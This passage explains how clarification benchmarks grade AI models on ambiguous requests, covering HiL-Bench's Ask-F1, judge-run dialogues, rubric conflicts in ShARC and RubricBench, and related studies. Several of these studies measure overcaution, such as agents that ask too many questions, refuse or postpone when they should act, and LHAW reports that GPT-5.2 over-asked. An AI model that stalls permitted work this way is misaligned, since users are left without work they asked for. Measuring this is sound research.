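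### Keeping the ambiguity on purpose

Balepur and colleagues argue that researchers should introduce messy input systematically if coping with it is part of the task. They are responding to the view that benchmarks should keep ambiguous items because real users write ambiguous requests. An accidentally ambiguous item with one hidden answer mostly tests whether the model interprets it as the item's author did. A real user can answer a question or correct a wrong assumption, and the grading has to allow for both.

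For the bus item, a model has four sensible ways to respond:

- It can write a summary that satisfies every reading, such as three 12-word bullets. No question is necessary, and asking one would waste the user's time.
- It can ask whether the limit covers the opening line. The grader must decide whether the question was worth asking, and someone has to answer it before the model can finish.
- It can say that it applied the limit to the bullets alone. The grader must check that this is a reasonable reading and that the summary fits it.
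- It can silently choose the likeliest reading. The grader then needs evidence of what most users mean, and has to decide what to do when they split 60 to 40.

The first way isn't available when the readings conflict, for example when "next Friday" could be either of two dates.

Most recent clarification benchmarks concentrate on asking. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 programming and database tasks and hid three to five pieces of information in each. They call these gaps "blockers". An agent can put questions to a simulated human, which is a language model with a list of the blockers and their solutions. The main measure combines precision, the share of questions that address a blocker, with recall, the share of blockers that the agent resolves:

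Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five blockers has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks when given all the information and 39.3% when it had to ask for it. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86.0% to 5.3%.

Trinh and colleagues accept a blocker only if it has a single solution that an agent can't guess. This makes grading much clearer, but it excludes requests like the bus item, where a cautious response or a stated assumption would serve the user well.

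*When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) uses a judge to run the whole conversation. The judge decides whether each reply is a question or a final answer, plays the user when the model asks something, and grades the final answer. The rubric lists the details that the researchers removed from the original question. "Coverage" is the share of final answers that the model gives after obtaining all of these details, and a separate measure counts models that keep asking once they have them.

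Other benchmarks try not to reward asking in every case. *AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs each unclear case with a similar one in which the agent should act. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) separates acting on the wrong target from doing more than the user wanted, and divides inaction into asking, refusing, postponing and producing nothing. *LHAW* measures how much each question improves an agent's results. By that measure, GPT-5.2 asked too many questions and the Gemini models asked too few.

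Agents in AM-Bench get no answers to their questions, so Huang and colleagues estimate how much answers might help by replacing the result of each run that included a question with the same agent's average on the complete task. When the goal is missing, estimated success rises from 12.5% to 36.6%. When the constraints are missing, it rises only from 0% to 3.2%, because agents rarely asked about constraints that nothing in the request suggested. These estimates are optimistic because they treat a single question on any subject as if the user had replied with the full specification.

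### When the clarification rubric is unclear

Grading a model's questions raises the same problem, because "asked a useful question" is also ambiguous. If HiL-Bench's list for the bus item contained only the scope of the word limit, and a model asked about that and the intended audience, the simulated human would reply "irrelevant question" to the second. This would cut precision to 50% and Ask-F1 to 67%, even though many users would welcome the question. *LHAW*'s simulated user would instead tell the agent to use its best judgement.

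The list of missing details can also be too long. Zhao and colleagues shorten a medical question to "A patient presents with chest pain. Based on the ECG, what is the diagnosis?" Their rubric requires the model to ask about the patient's age and medical history, whether the pain began suddenly, and the ECG findings. A model that asks only for the ECG findings and then gives the right diagnosis counts as accurate but fails on coverage. The rubric lists what the researchers deleted, which may be more than a doctor would need.

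Replies that both give an answer and ask a clarifying question are also hard to classify. A model might summarise the report, say that it counted only the bullets, and ask whether that was right. Su and Cardie told their judge to count any reply with a clarifying question as asking, even if it also gave an answer. Zhao and colleagues' judge has to classify such a reply as either a question or a final answer, and the choice affects whether the conversation continues.

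Even the reference answers can conflict. ShARC tests whether a model can apply a rule to someone's situation or ask for a missing fact. Xiao and Cai found two ShARC records with the same rule, scenario and question about whether a person qualifies for a benefit. The reference answer is "No" in one record, and in the other it is a question about whether the person is Native American. The fact that distinguishes the records is in a field the model isn't given, so a model that always gives the same response to the same input must get one of them wrong.

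*RubricBench* (2026) describes a similar disagreement between rubrics. A user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. Under a rubric written by people, a reply that points this out passes and one that invents the missing assumptions fails. Under a rubric written by a model, the verdicts are reversed because the rubric requires a number. Neither rubric settles how to score a reply that openly assumes a rate. If the 120,000 is a single deposit with yearly compounding, it grows to about 291,000 at 3% and 519,000 at 5%, so the assumed rate matters a great deal, but a user who can see it can easily correct it. Whoever writes such an item has to decide in advance whether a labelled assumption earns credit, and tell the model being tested whether anyone is there to answer a question.
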